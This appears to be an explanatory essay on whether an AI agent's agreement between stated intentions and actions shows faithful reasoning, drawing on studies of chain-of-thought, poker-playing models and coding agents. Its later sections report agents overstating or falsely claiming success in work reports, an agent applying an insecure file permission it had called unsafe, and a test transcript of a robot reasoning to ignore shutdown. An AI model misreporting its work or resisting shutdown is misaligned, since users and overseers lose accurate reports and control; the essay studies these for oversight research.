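# Does agreement between an AI agent's stated intentions and its actions show faithful reasoning?

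## Agent transcripts, stated intentions and the meaning of faithfulness

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It runs a command, searches the web or edits a file, then uses the result to choose its next step. The model usually also writes about what it has found, what it will do next and why. Developers, safety researchers and users read this text to learn why the agent acts as it does, and they tend to trust it more when the agent then does what it said it would do. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* when it accurately describes what produced the action. An agent can do what it said it would do for reasons other than the ones it gave, so agreement between its words and actions may be weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems.

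A good deal of research depends on written reasoning being faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning. About 22 percent of them based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that this reasoning reflects a model's actual computation.

### What a transcript contains

A transcript, which some developers call a trace or a trajectory, is the record of one agent run. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines it as everything in the run, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. OpenAI's developer guide *Trace grading* gives much the same definition. A transcript can differ from what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by saying that it has booked a flight, but only the airline database shows whether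 a reservation exists.

The reasoning in a transcript is the model's chain of thought, the ordinary text it writes before an answer or an action. The software developer Armin Ronacher explained in August 2026 that the model learns to put its thinking into a scratchpad at the start of its response, and that special markers separate the scratchpad from the answer.

A language model produces text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and its input for each piece is everything that stands before it. That includes the instructions, the results of earlier commands and the model's own words so far. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, puts this in notation. Given a prompt *p*, the model first draws a chain of thought *c* from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt, and then draws its answer *a* from a distribution that depends on both:

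*c* ~ P(*c* | *p*), then *a* ~ P(*a* | *p*, *c*)

For an agent, *a* is the next action and *p* includes all the results so far. A sentence such as "I will update the library" therefore becomes part of the input from which the model produces its next command. The notation doesn't specify how much the sentence affects that command, and the model could produce the same command without it.

### Which reasoning outsiders can read

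DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral return the chain of thought as the model wrote it, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). A user can also ask a model to think step by step, and the steps then appear in the reply itself.

For most of the newest closed models, outsiders can see at most a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and on the newest models developers receive no reasoning text unless they ask for it. On several of these models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, models in the Gemini 3 series generate full thoughts, but developers see only a summary of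 them.

The hidden text can still affect what these models do next. Anthropic's system, for instance, gives developers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they must send back with each tool result so that the model can continue from it. The agent's next action can therefore depend on reasoning that the person checking the transcript has never seen. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, ran into this problem while auditing transcripts from safety tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only summaries, often one plain sentence per step. GPT-5.4 returned no reasoning under the default settings, so Santano had to leave it out of the results.

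Several recent Claude models also write what Anthropic calls progress updates, short notes just before a tool call on what the model has found and what it is about to do. In a sample from the documentation, the model writes that some code never refreshes an expired login token and that it will edit the code to fix this, and the edit follows. The note is almost purely a statement of intention, but Anthropic describes these notes as written for the person watching, not as reasoning. The developer again receives a summary, while the model gets the full note back. Anyone who compares that summary with the action is comparing one model's paraphrase with another model's behavior, and the paraphrase could have left out a reason or a sign of hesitation.

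### Faithfulness and its neighbors

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Suppose one program makes a decision and a second program, trained on explanations that people wrote, composes a reason for it. That reason may convince everybody even if it is unrelated to how the first program decided.

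Barez and colleagues set a more exact standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another. It need not list every internal computation, but it is incomplete if it omits a critical cause. A step in the explanation is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite doesn't change the conclusion.

Faithfulness is also different from correctness. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right answer and described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a valid method. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had partly relied on something closer to a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The explanation was therefore correct as arithmetic but unfaithful to how the model had reached its answer. Conversely, an agent that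 misreads an error log, acts on the misreading and gives that reading as its reason has faithfully described bad reasoning.

Researchers have not fully settled whether a faithful explanation must also show sound reasoning. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues made correct procedure part of the definition of faithfulness. In the 2026 version, they call sound reasoning "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason badly, but they also list soundness among properties that are jointly necessary. The looser reading is more useful for agents, because a supervisor who wants to know why an agent made a mistake needs a true account of the reasoning behind it, even if that reasoning was unsound.

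Say-do agreement is the match between an agent's stated decision and the action that follows, both of which appear in the transcript. According to Santano, an auditor can judge from a transcript alone whether the reasoning leads to the answer, but testing faithfulness takes an experiment, and reasoning that fits its answer perfectly may be "entirely post-hoc". For example, a hiring agent might write that it will reject an applicant for lack of experience, and then do so. If the applicant's name tipped the decision, the action matches the stated decision but the stated reason is false.

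The remaining property is causal dependence, the degree to which the action would change if someone changed the written reasoning. It is the closest to faithfulness and the easiest to mistake for it. Suppose an agent writes "the tests are slow, so I will skip them", and would have run the tests had someone deleted that sentence. The action depends on the sentence, but the agent may have written it only because its instructions promised a bonus for finishing early, which it never mentions. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) makes a related distinction between what a model's output actually depends on, as shown by its behavior, and what a reader would infer it depends on from the meaning of the steps.

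### One transcript, four explanations

Here is an invented transcript. A user has asked an agent to find out why a software project no longer builds, that is, why the computer can no longer turn its source code into a working program. The agent reads the error log and writes:

> The build fails because the date library is out of date. I will update it and run the build again.

The agent then runs the command that updates the library, and the build succeeds.

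The transcript contains a stated reason (the library is out of date) and a stated decision (to update it), followed by an action. A reader can compare the decision with the action directly, since both are in the transcript. It is harder to check whether the reason led to the decision, because the transcript shows only that the agent wrote one next to the other. The successful build suggests that the diagnosis was correct, but not that the agent chose the update because of it.

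The simplest explanation is that the agent worked out from the log that the library was old and chose the update for that reason. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) draws this as a path from the prompt to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer. There is some evidence that decisions form during the writing. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that reasons before deciding whether to intervene or hold back, using probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict the decision from the model's internal activations. Through most of the reasoning, the probes did about as well as a baseline that relied on the text. Near the end, their score rose sharply, reaching 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The decision seems to have formed during the reasoning, although a probe cannot show that the written reasons shaped it.

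The prompt may also have produced both the words and the action. Suppose the agent's instructions include the line "keep all libraries current". That line could lead the agent to write the sentence about the date library and, separately, to run the update. The agent would then have run the update even if it had written nothing. *Correlation or Causation* (2025), which classifies the causal structures that may lie behind a model's answer, calls this a common cause. Researchers can test for such influences by planting a suggested answer in the prompt and checking whether the model reports following it.

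Alternatively, the agent may have decided first and fitted the reason to the decision. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) contrasts two ways of running a model that acts on what it sees. In "think-then-act", the model writes its reasoning first and the decision draws on it. In "decide-then-explain", the model commits to a decision before it writes an explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the decision. We cannot tell from the order of the text in the invented transcript when the model made its choice, even though the transcript looks like "think-then-act" because the words come before the command.

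Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early choices in two small reasoning models with public weights. They trained probes on the models' activations just before the first word of reasoning to predict whether the model would call a tool. The probes scored above 0.9, on the same scale, in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers then pushed the activations toward a tool call. In one case, the user had asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available was a volume control. Without the push, the model wrote that it had no way to play music, and declined. With the push, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. Its stated reason, decision and action agree, but the researchers' push caused the change, and that push appears nowhere in the text.

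In the song example, the researchers kept up the push while the model was writing. The example is therefore good evidence that a model will supply reasons for a decision that comes from outside, but weaker evidence that the decision was complete before the first word. The probe results are more direct evidence about timing. The early reading matched the reading at the end of the reasoning in somewhat over 80 percent of cases, so the reasoning may have changed the decision in the rest.

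The fourth explanation lies in the agent's training. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained an agent that operates phone apps, using a reward with two parts:

*reward* = λ × *correct action* + (1 − λ) × *match between thought and action*

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a set of rules scores how well the action fits the intent in the written reasoning. An agent trained this way would tend to update the library once it had written that it would, because the reward for matching doesn't depend on why it wrote that. Such training is therefore compatible with any of the other explanations, since it explains why the agent acts on its decision but leaves open what led to the decision.

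Real runs may well mix these processes, with both the prompt and the written reasoning influencing the action. Rereading the transcript will not show how much each contributes. As *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) points out, different causal structures can produce the same observations and still respond differently to interventions. An experimenter could, for example, replace the sentence about the date library with one that blames a full disk, then let the agent continue. If the written reason caused the action, the agent should start clearing space. If the prompt or an earlier decision caused it, the agent should probably update the library anyway. To see the effect of training the agent to match its words and actions, the experimenter would instead change the stated decision and check whether the action follows the new one.

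### The tempting argument

The step from agreement to faithfulness feels short because people seldom write out what lies between. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The agent did what it said it would do.
2. An agent that does what it said is acting on the decision it stated.
3. The agent stated reasons for that decision.
4. Those stated reasons are what produced the decision. **(This step needs support.)**
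5. Therefore the agent's stated reasoning is faithful.

Anyone with the full transcript can check premises 1 and 3. Premise 2 is open to some doubt, since the agent might have updated the library regardless of what it wrote, but it is a reasonable working assumption in many cases. Premise 4 concerns the link from reasons to decision, whereas the agreement in premise 1 concerns the link from decision to action. Premises 1 and 3 can both hold under all four explanations above, including the one in which the agent made up the reason afterward.

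The word "faithful" makes this mistake easier because it is used in two senses. Hu and colleagues define faithfulness for their phone agent partly as acting in line with the intent in its reasoning. That is a sensible goal for a phone agent, and they do not infer from such agreement that the stated reasons are the true ones. But a reader who takes "faithful" to mean giving a true account of causes, and who reads that training made an agent more "faithful", reaches the conclusion in line 5 without any support for premise 4.

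Disagreement between an agent's stated intentions and its actions is more informative than agreement. If the agent writes that it will update the library and then deletes the failing test, the stated reasoning is a flawed account of that action. Santano treats such a mismatch as a problem whether it stems from confusion, rationalization or strategy. Agreement rules out that failure, but it does not favor the explanation that the stated reason produced the decision over the other three explanations of agreement, because we would expect agreement under all four.

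## What checks of words against actions measure

In a say-do check, the researcher works out from the transcript which action the agent said it would take and which action it took, then scores whether the two match.

Actions are fairly easy to read because an agent has to issue them in a format that a computer accepts. Intentions are written in ordinary prose, and much of the error comes from interpreting it. An agent may discuss several options before it picks one, or write "I'll fix this" without saying how. If the person or program reading the text picks out the wrong option, an agent that did exactly what it said will seem not to have done it. The result also depends on the scoring rule. If the agent that promised to update the date library had also updated a second library, that would be a mismatch under a strict rule but not under a lenient one.

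### Poker with a marked decision

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured how much the result of such a check depends on how researchers read the stated intention. Wang built a simulator for Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players bet on two private cards and up to five shared ones. A language model played every seat. On each turn, it received its cards, the size of the pot and the available actions, and it replied with short structured text naming its action. Every player started each hand with 10,000 chips, so losses did not carry over.

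Three models played 200 hands each: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which its developer trained to reason before answering. The four seats at a table used the same model with different instructions. One seat was told only to win chips, while two others also got a playing style or a betting rule. The fourth had to think step by step, then write "DECISION:" on one line and its action on the next and last line: fold (give up the hand), check (pass), call (match the current bet) or raise (increase it).

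Wang used two programs to extract the stated decision. A phrase parser searched the reasoning for wording such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The other program read only the decision line, or tag.

| Model | Mismatch, phrase parser | Responses parsed | Mismatch, decision tag | Responses parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
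| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not meaningful | under 1% | 1.4% | 62% |

The phrase parser did badly because models also mention actions they reject when they reason about a bet. In a sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger", the parser often picked the rejected action. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning in a separate field, which left the parser almost no text to parse. The model also sometimes ended its turn before writing the tag, which explains the 62 percent.

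Haiku's two rates probably come from different hands, since the 95 percent rate matches a separate, larger run with a more detailed prompt. The Flash-Lite comparison looks cleaner and shows a similar drop.

The format also partly explains the low rates. The model writes "DECISION: raise" and then, almost immediately, the action "raise", so it only has to repeat itself to be consistent. The 0.7 percent rate shows that Haiku rarely contradicts a decision it has just written down. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent acts on an intention it stated an hour earlier, at the start of a long task.

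### Decisions that do not follow from the reasons

Wang used the more detailed prompt to examine the earlier link, from reasons to decision. Every seat now had to write four labeled lines before acting. The first gave its equity, an estimate of its chance of winning, and the second gave the pot odds, which express the price of staying in:

*pot odds* = *cost of calling* / (*pot* + *cost of calling*)

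The third line restated a fixed rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. The fourth line gave the decision.

In one logged hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Its equity was almost twice the threshold for raising (0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217), so under the rule it should have raised. Haiku decided to call, explaining that a raise was not justified "given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents". An agent that says "call" and then calls passes a say-do check, even when, as here, its decision doesn't follow from its own numbers.

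To find out how often this happens, Wang compared Haiku's decision on each turn with a reference action. The simulator chose the reference by estimating the true chance of winning from 500 random simulations and applying a similar rule to the result. Over 150 hands, Haiku agreed with the reference in 62.1 percent of 1,928 readable decisions. Wang could sort 653 of the disagreements by cause. In 37.8 percent of them, Haiku's estimate of its equity was off by more than 0.15, and another 28.8 percent were close calls near a threshold. In the remaining 33.4 percent, or 218 decisions, Haiku had plausible numbers and the correct rule but announced a decision that did not follow from them. Such misapplications made up a much smaller share of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, 8.4 percent of 466, while about half of its errors came from poor estimates.

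Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5 percent erred toward caution. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would err in both directions, so something else, probably a habit of hedging, was overriding the rule. But when the rule calls for a raise, every possible mistake is a cautious one, so a random slip would look like hedging too. The size of the errors is stronger evidence. Haiku's stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by an average of 0.19, which is hard to explain as a near miss.

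Wang also tested the hedging account by telling the model in two of the four seats to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6 to 68.8 percent. But the instruction also required the model to raise "even with a weak-looking hand", so the improvement may come from that requirement rather than from the missing caveats.

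Wang points out that this test compares the model's lines with one another, so the reference doesn't have to be good poker. That is true for any single hand but not quite true for the percentages, because Wang sorted only the decisions that departed from the reference.

More importantly, the test checks whether the decision follows from the stated numbers and rule, not what caused the decision. If Haiku had first settled on a raise and then written down numbers to justify it, the hand would pass. In the logged hand, the decision doesn't follow from the rule, but the rule is crude, and a sensible player might call with a middling hand against several opponents. Haiku's remark about marginal strength comes after the decision line in the log, so it cannot have influenced that line, but it could still accurately describe why Haiku called.

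### Scanning ordinary transcripts

Few transcripts contain a numerical rule that a program can check. Santano's reasoning consistency scanning, from July 2026, puts the same kind of question to ordinary prose. A transcript is consistent if the answer reflects the priorities, conclusions or direction that the reasoning established. The answer need not be correct, and a model may consider several options or express doubt on the way. A second language model, the scanner, reads each transcript and looks for six faults in a fixed order:

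- absent reasoning, where the text never engages with the question
- contradictory reasoning, which argues for incompatible conclusions
- apparent confusion, which is incoherent and builds toward no conclusion
- reasoning reversal, where the reasoning concludes one thing and the answer commits to another
- reasoning abandonment, where the answer ignores specific considerations that the reasoning raised
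- perfunctory reasoning, which is too thin to have plausibly produced the answer

Of these, reversal is the closest to a mismatch between what an agent says it will do and what it does. The others mostly concern the quality or amount of reasoning.

Santano tested the scanner on 60 transcripts with known labels, drawn from an evaluation that looks for self-preservation, power-seeking and deception. Santano left 15 consistent transcripts unedited. Another 32 contained one of the six faults, generally because Santano had edited the reasoning or the answer. In one, a warehouse robot reasons that it will ignore a shutdown signal and keep sorting packages, and Santano rewrote its answer to accept the shutdown. The other 13 were borderline or had no answer to assess. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the scanner, overall precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.71, so its flags were nearly always right, but it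 missed more than a quarter of what it should have found, including all five examples of contradictory reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same instructions, had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.63.

Santano then scanned unedited transcripts from three models, and the scanner flagged between 0 and 26 percent of them, depending on the model and the task. On open-ended moral questions, the rate was about 1 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 percent for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Rates were mostly higher on multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, reaching 26 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about which stage of a model's development a text comes from.

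Many of the flagged cases lack reasoning, and fewer have reasoning that conflicts with the answer. Gemini's 26 percent consists largely of perfunctory reasoning, but Santano had only summaries of that reasoning, which may be thinner than the reasoning itself. One of the DeepSeek transcripts marked as absent reasoning has an empty reasoning field. Some flags are debatable. In one transcript, gpt-oss-120b considers adding general remarks on ethics, concludes "We'll do a brief refusal", and does so. The scanner marked this as abandonment because the remarks never appeared.

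Other researchers have had similar trouble with model-based scanners. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used two models to look for a different problem, flaws in the tests themselves. The models' agreement with human graders was 0.42 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the two models often flagged different transcripts.

### Agents that use phones, computers and code

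In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a related check on six models that operate phone apps, using three collections of tasks that record the correct action at each step. A separate model read the agent's reasoning, along with the screenshot and in some cases the history, and predicted the action that the reasoning implied. The researchers counted an execution gap when the reasoning implied the correct action but the agent did something else, and a reasoning gap when the agent acted correctly but its reasoning implied something else. Execution gaps occurred in 2 to 22 percent of steps and reasoning gaps in 2 to 11 percent, depending on the agent and the tasks.

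These figures are hard to interpret because the model that read the reasoning made many errors. It agreed with human labels 77 to 94 percent of the time. For one agent and task collection, it misjudged 23 percent of the labeled steps, while the two gaps together came to 13 percent. The labels also exclude steps on which the two human annotators disagreed, which were presumably harder.

One example from Dong and colleagues shows how a false mismatch can arise. A user wants to hear news podcasts in the New York Times app. The agent writes that it is in the wrong section and will click the back button in the top left corner, then issues the phone's "back" command, which is the correct action. The researchers list this as a reasoning gap, though most people would say the agent did what it said. Their method probably treats a tap on an on-screen button and the phone's back command as different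 actions.

The method can also miss mismatches. When the reasoning and the action are both wrong, it labels the step "both wrong" whether or not the two agree.

Human readers found much lower rates in software agents. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied 120 runs of three agents that repair code and judged by hand whether each action followed from the thought before it. The action did not follow in 1.4 percent of cases for RepairAgent, 3.2 percent for OpenHands and 3.7 percent for AutoCodeRover. Mismatches were more common in failed runs. For OpenHands, the rate was 3.5 percent in failed runs and 1.0 percent in successful ones. Some mismatches had serious consequences. RepairAgent had found a plausible fix for one bug and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The correct patch was available at step 6, and the run went on to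 step 38.

A low rate of mismatches in hand-labeled data is partly due to how broad the stated intentions are. If an agent writes that it needs to inspect where a function appears and then searches the code for it, the action fits the intention, but several other actions would fit too.

Sometimes it isn't clear what the agent has decided. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave computer-using agents tasks that were risky, ambiguous or self-contradictory. One task was to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, which lets every user of the machine read, change and run them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that this was insecure and that 700, which limits access to the owner, would be safer. It then set the permissions to 777 anyway. The researchers give this as an example of what they call a thought-action disconnect, but don't report how often it happens.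 However, the agent had ended by writing that, if the user still wanted 777, the next step was to run the command. A checker who treats the recommendation of 700 as the agent's decision will score a mismatch, while one who relies on the last sentence will probably score a match.

### Reports of finished work

Agents also describe their work after they have done it. Such a report cannot have influenced the actions it covers, so checking it answers a different question from checking a stated intention. It shows whether the report matches the record of what the agent did.

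Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 162 of them, or 37.24 percent, they found at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. They call such claims unfaithful, but they use the term for a poor match with the record of the work, not for false reasons given for it.

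Yang and colleagues classified 339 other claims that agents had admitted were false or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 misstated which actions the agent had taken or when. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the update the user had asked for never arrived.

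This helps explain how agents can follow their stated decisions in at least 96 percent of steps and still write false reports so often. An agent controls the next move it says it will make, but its report makes claims about the effects of many moves, which it may not have checked. A report also has more chances to be wrong. Those that Yang and colleagues used to test an automatic detector averaged nearly six checkable claims each.

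Published rates of false reporting vary enormously, mainly because researchers count different things:

- Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 22.58 percent of those episodes, and its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 even as objections became less frequent overall.
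- Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counted only severe misrepresentations of success and found them in about 2 percent of 8,600 real sessions.
- Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked at failed customer-service tasks. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 percent of the failures in the airline setting and 47 percent in retail, but in only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. As a share of all 9,876 runs, including successful ones, false claims of success come to about 6 percent.
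- *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents modify other agents and then checked what the modified agents said about their own work. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a working product to test, the logs contradicted at least one such statement.

Confident wording can mislead automatic checks of reports, just as it misleads readers. Advani asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The judges gave higher marks to runs that ended in confident claims of completion, regardless of what had happened. More specific instructions seem to help. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent of them. A detector built on the same model, with guidance based on their list of common faults, caught 87 percent.

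Even when a check reliably detects a false report, it does not show why the agent made it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examined agents that move around and handle objects, some of which declared success before they had made any progress. Such an agent may have misjudged the state of its task, or it may declare success by default when it stops, regardless of the evidence. The test could not distinguish these causes because both produce the same behavior.

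## How often words and actions would agree anyway

A say-do check covers only cases where an agent announced a decision. It doesn't measure how often the agent takes the same action without announcing it, and a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret without that figure. Psychologists called behavior analysts, who study how behavior depends on its circumstances and consequences, argued over this problem in the 1980s. They call a match between saying and doing *correspondence*, and they usually studied it by comparing what children said they would do with what the children then did.

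### Two probabilities

In *Saying and Doing*, Matthews, Shimoff and Catania (1987) proposed judging correspondence by how likely a person is to do something after saying they will, and how likely they are to do it when they haven't said so. Correspondence is positive when the first probability is high and the second is low. A single occasion can't show this, because the person either spoke or didn't.

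The difference between the two is the contingency, written ΔP:

ΔP = P(*doing* | *saying*) − P(*doing* | *not saying*)

The measure runs from −1 to 1. Matthews and colleagues took the approach from research on nonverbal behavior, where psychologists had used it to study how animals learn that one event signals another. *Classical Conditioning* (Eelen, 2018), a translation of a 1980 chapter, gives the example of an animal that sometimes sees a light and sometimes gets an electric shock. If shocks are more likely after the light than without it, the animal comes to fear the light. If shocks are equally likely either way, the light acquires no special meaning, even though light and shock often coincide, and the animal comes to fear the whole setting instead.

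A contingency space is a square graph with one of the two probabilities on each axis. Along one diagonal they are equal and ΔP is zero. The corners are easiest to describe with some invented values:

| Pattern | Doing after saying | Doing without saying | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive correspondence | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Negative correspondence | 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.85 |
| Action nearly always happens | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
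| Action rarely happens | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

In negative correspondence, stating an intention makes the action less likely. For example, an agent might run the tests at once if it writes nothing about them, but usually finish without running them if it first writes "I will run the tests at the end". A say-do check would give this agent a very low score, as it would the agent in the last row. But a reader can predict this agent's behavior well by expecting the opposite of what it says, while the other agent's statements carry no information about what it will do.

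Matthews and colleagues define positive correspondence as requiring one value to be high and the other low, so a positive ΔP is a weaker condition. For example, values of 0.55 and 0.45 give a ΔP of 0.10, even though both are close to 0.5.

### The dispute over complexity

Stokes, Osnes and Guevremont (1987), in a commentary also called *Saying and Doing*, objected that this analysis "may be more complex than is necessary". They were interested in applied and clinical work, and their central question was whether people do what they say. This is reasonable for many purposes, such as when a therapist mainly wants to know whether a client practiced an exercise as promised.

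The original team, Catania, Shimoff and Matthews, replied the same year in *Correspondence Between Definitions and Procedures* (1987). They thought the two sides' definitions were close, but that their critics' version depended on particular experimental procedures, so researchers might have to revise it as their methods improved. They also insisted on distinguishing a single instance of correspondence from correspondence as a class of behavior. A child who promises to play with a ball and then does so shows one instance. To identify the class, a researcher has to observe many opportunities, including some in which the child says nothing about the ball.

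For a user who only needs the tests to be run, it is enough to know how often the agent does what it says. If it runs the tests 99 percent of the times it says it will, its statements predict its actions well. But finding out whether the statements have anything to do with the actions requires comparing that rate with how often the agent runs the tests when it says nothing about them.

Occasions when someone acts without first stating an intention can be hard to find. In *Generalization of Say-Do Correspondence*, Luciano, Herruzo and Barnes-Holmes (2001) asked preschool children which of three figures they would touch in the next room, and prompted them if necessary until they answered in a full sentence, so each of these trials began with a statement. Comparing how often a child touches the top figure after naming it and after naming a different one would still show whether the action varies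 with the content of the statement, but not what the child would have done if nobody had asked.

Agents' actions with and without a stated intention are also hard to compare. Wang's poker-playing agents had to write a decision before every action, so there were no actions without one to compare. When a company returns only a summary of a model's reasoning, the summary may omit a stated intention, and a researcher may then wrongly count the run as having none.

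### An agent that nearly always runs its tests

Suppose a coding agent completes 1,000 runs. In 900 of them, it writes that it will run the tests before finishing, and in the other 100 it doesn't mention tests.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Runs with tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will run the tests" | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Nothing about tests | 100 | 99 | 99% |

A say-do check would show 99 percent agreement. But ΔP is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, so knowing whether the agent made the statement does not help predict whether it will run the tests. The agreement rate here just measures how often this agent runs tests. Agents do many things almost every time, such as opening a file before they edit it, so announcements of such actions will nearly always come true.

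People find this kind of pattern hard to judge. In the experiments reported in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, the contingency between two events was always zero, yet participants consistently judged the events to be positively related. Someone who reads 900 transcripts in which the promise precedes the tests, but none of the other 100, seems at least as likely to make that mistake.

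A ΔP of zero in these counts does not prove that the words had no effect, partly because there were only 100 silent runs. With 99 successes in those runs, the agent's true success rate without a statement could plausibly be as low as 95 percent, so stating the intention could still have a small effect.

The other reason is that the runs without the sentence may differ from the rest. Imagine that the agent writes the sentence only on long tasks, where it would otherwise forget the tests half the time, and leaves it out on short tasks, where it hardly ever forgets them. The sentence would then keep the agent from forgetting the tests in hundreds of runs, but the table would look the same. Cheng and Novick (1992) note that psychologists have generally regarded covariation, a change in the probability of an effect when a possible cause is present, as necessary but insufficient for inferring a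 cause. This example shows that covariation is necessary only if the occasions with and without the cause are otherwise alike.

### A shared cause can produce a high ΔP

A high ΔP does not prove that the words affect the actions. Another invented agent was also observed over 1,000 runs. In 500 runs, it said it would run the tests, and it did so in 461 of them, or 92.2 percent. In the other 500, it said nothing and ran the tests in 119, or 23.8 percent. ΔP is about 0.68, which looks like strong positive correspondence.

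Now suppose that half of the projects came with written instructions to run the tests:

| Instructions | What the agent wrote | Runs | Runs with tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for tests | "I will run the tests" | 475 | 456 | 96% |
| Ask for tests | Nothing about tests | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| Don't mention tests | "I will run the tests" | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Don't mention tests | Nothing about tests | 475 | 95 | 20% |

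Within each half, the projects have the same instructions and the agent runs the tests equally often whether or not it says it will, so ΔP is zero. The instructions lead the agent to say it will run the tests and, separately, to run them. When the two halves are pooled, most runs with a statement come from projects that ask for tests, and most runs without one come from projects that don't. The instructions are therefore a common cause, one of the four explanations of the date-library transcript, and here they account for the entire difference in the pooled runs.

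Stokes and colleagues, who criticized contingency-space analysis, pointed out that a third variable can make saying and doing rise and fall together, according to Perez's (2017) review of behavioral accounts, *Explicações comportamentais da correspondência dizer-fazer*. For example, a reward can make both a promise and the promised behavior more frequent without the promise regulating the behavior. Perez adds that saying and doing can also follow one another while depending on completely different variables. If those variables are unrelated, ΔP should be near zero over enough occasions. So ΔP can expose agreement between unrelated words and actions, but it can't distinguish words that affect the action from words that share a cause with it.

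In the second example, a researcher who had kept the instructions could split the runs by instruction and discover the problem. That only works for causes that somebody has thought of and recorded. If the shared cause is a choice the model made internally before it wrote anything, the data may contain no record of that choice. More transcripts would make the estimate of ΔP more precise but would not show what causes it. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change the words while keeping everything else the same.

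### What one agreement is worth

Agreement can still count as evidence of faithful reasoning, and its strength depends on how much more likely it is under faithful reasoning than under some rival account. The standard way to calculate this is with a likelihood ratio:

*new odds* = *old odds* × P(*observation* | *faithful*) / P(*observation* | *rival*)

The rival account might be that the agent decides first and then makes up a reason. Suppose its words and actions would match 97 percent of the time under that account and 99 percent under faithful reasoning. These values are invented, though they are close to the 96 to 99 percent that Bouzenia and Pradel's hand-labeled data imply for software agents. Suppose also that an observer initially gives each account a probability of 50 percent.

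After one agreement, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02, and the probability of faithful reasoning rises from 50 to about 50.5 percent. After one disagreement, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.03, or one third, and the probability falls from 50 to 25 percent.

A mismatch changes the observer's confidence much more than a match does because agreement is likely under both accounts. Averaged over the two, the chance of a match is 98 percent, so a match provides little evidence. A mismatch is rare under both accounts, but only a third as likely under faithful reasoning. The expected rise and fall in confidence must also balance, because an observer who expected to become more confident on average should already be more confident. Here, a 98 percent chance of rising by about half a percentage point offsets a 2 percent chance of falling by 25 points.

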